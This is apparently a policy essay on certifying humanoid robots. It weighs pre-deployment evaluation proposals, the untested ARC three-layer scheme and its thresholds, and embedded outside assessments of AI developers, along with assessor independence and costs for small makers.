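Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require safety evaluations and certification before deployment. Each system would have a published account of its training, safety results and intended settings, and regulators could audit the makers. The requirements would depend on the risk, so a robotic toy would face different tests from a self-driving limousine. The evaluator could be a national laboratory, perhaps within an AI safety institute, or a private body. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test features such as materials and locking mechanisms, to carry out these evaluations.

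A great advantage of this proposal is that makers could not avoid it, but it leaves open the hardest decisions, including what the tests are and who runs them. Perlo and colleagues also mention a stricter option, under which governments would allow only systems with quantified proof of safety. No general-purpose humanoid could meet that standard today if the proof had to cover its learned behaviour.

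Industry-led standards could supply some of the tests. Perlo and colleagues support them alongside legislation, partly because companies have the technical knowledge and can revise a standard faster than the large international bodies can. Agility Robotics would give voluntary standards priority over regulation. Companies might compete on safety, as Apple does on privacy, but Perlo and colleagues warn that competition could also lead them to rush. Voluntary standards also give families little protection.

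Notified bodies already have the legal power to refuse a certificate, and they know how to audit factories and read test reports. But EU law may not require them to assess the robot if a frozen model does not count as self-evolving. Makers also choose and pay the body that assesses them. The most practical arrangement is probably compulsory outside assessment of any humanoid heavy enough to injure someone in a fall. A notified body would lead the assessment and bring in specialists on learned models, while a public laboratory would hold the secret test items and check the assessors' work.

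### ARC, an untested three-layer proposal

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, published in September, set out a scheme that would cover everything from the model to the workplace. ARC, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, is an untested proposal, and its authors describe it as "not an established certification or authorization system". It has three layers:

- **Model:** an AI laboratory or a group of benchmark developers tests the model with Google's ASIMOV-Agentic.
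- **Complete robot:** an independent accredited body scores the robot on eight abilities, including whether it recognises when it should not act.
- **Site:** the operator and a named person authorise one robot to do one kind of task at one site.

Under the site layer, evidence from a controlled industrial site does not count towards permission in a care home, nor does evidence from a care home count towards permission in a private household. A robot that learns on site gets less autonomy than one with a frozen model. Tasks that involve physically helping someone always need live supervision.

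ARC also avoids relying on averages alone. In one invented example, a care-home robot has a weighted average of 857 but scores 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. It therefore gets a conditional result and must work under closer supervision.

The numerical thresholds are less convincing. To earn more autonomy at a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. But by the rule of three, even 400 hours without an intervention would support only a claim that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Supporting the limit itself would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. Similarly, 400 hours without a serious injury would rule out only injury rates above 7,500 per million hours. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated the thresholds with data.

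The response to incidents could also backfire, because a near miss would automatically suspend the robot's permission. If a robot came too close to someone five times per 1,000 hours and each event counted as a near miss, it would average two suspensions in its first 400 hours. Its operator would have a strong reason to record fewer near misses.

Wybe Labs, the company behind ARC, wrote the second and third layers and could benefit if regulators adopted them. It has left open who would issue certificates and has not finished specifying how assessors would score a robot. An AI laboratory could also end up testing its own model in the first layer. Regulators could use the rules on sites and tasks now without adopting the whole scheme.

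### Whether assessors have the skills and access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished AI model miss a lot, because some dangers arise during development and many depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. The same applies to robots. An assessor who has only the finished robot can push it over and measure where it lands, but can't tell how many earlier versions failed or whether managers ignored a warning.

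Two frontier developers have recently given outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team also received company equipment and workspace.

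METR publishes its own findings. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A report three weeks later shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

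OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

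Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that includes access to safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

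The regulator should see all the evidence about a robot before approving it, even if the public does not. A redacted report may be enough for a public debate about AI progress, but not for approving a machine. The assessor also needs the power to refuse approval, which none of these agreements provides.

Robots also need a different rule on publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if a robot's stop function fails, the assessor should be able to tell the regulator the same day.

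Banning assessors from owning shares in the companies they assess is not enough to make them independent. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work closely resembles contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are its main audience, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Such work may improve safety, but it is weak evidence for outsiders. Notified bodies face a milder version of this problem because a maker can take its next product to another body. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the assessor and collecting the fee itself.

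Skills may be harder to provide than access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR and Apollo know how to test a language model, but testing a knee joint or a protective stop takes different skills. A machinery engineer may be able to test those parts but not the model. Evaluating the invented robot requires a team that covers mechanics, control systems, learned models and security, and at least one member has to understand how a fault in one part could cause another part to injure someone.

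### Cost, delay and small makers

The recent assessments give a rough idea of the effort. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo's project comes to two person-years if all six people work on it full-time. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, a two-person-year assessment would cost $500,000, excluding dummies and damaged robots. A maker selling 20,000 robots would pay $25 per robot, while one selling 500 would pay $1,000, or 5% of the price of a $20,000 robot.

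Small makers would therefore bear a much heavier burden, and some might give up or sell in countries with weaker rules. The regulator can reduce the cost without lowering the pass marks. The developer of a popular reasoning model could pay for one outside examination that would serve every robot maker using the model. Makers could also buy a safety controller that a notified body had already assessed, and public test sites could lend out the expensive dummies. A start-up that sells a light robot on a stable base would need fewer tests anyway, because it would have little to prove about falls.

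Delay also does harm. A six-month pilot may use up half of a start-up's remaining money, and people go on hurting their backs lifting boxes until the robot is approved. The regulator should therefore give the assessor a deadline for each decision. The harm from delay is also a good reason to approve a narrow use early, because the maker can earn money from 20 robots in marked lanes while it gathers evidence for the next stage. It is a weaker reason to be less strict about home use, because the people most likely to get hurt there include children who had no say in buying the robot.
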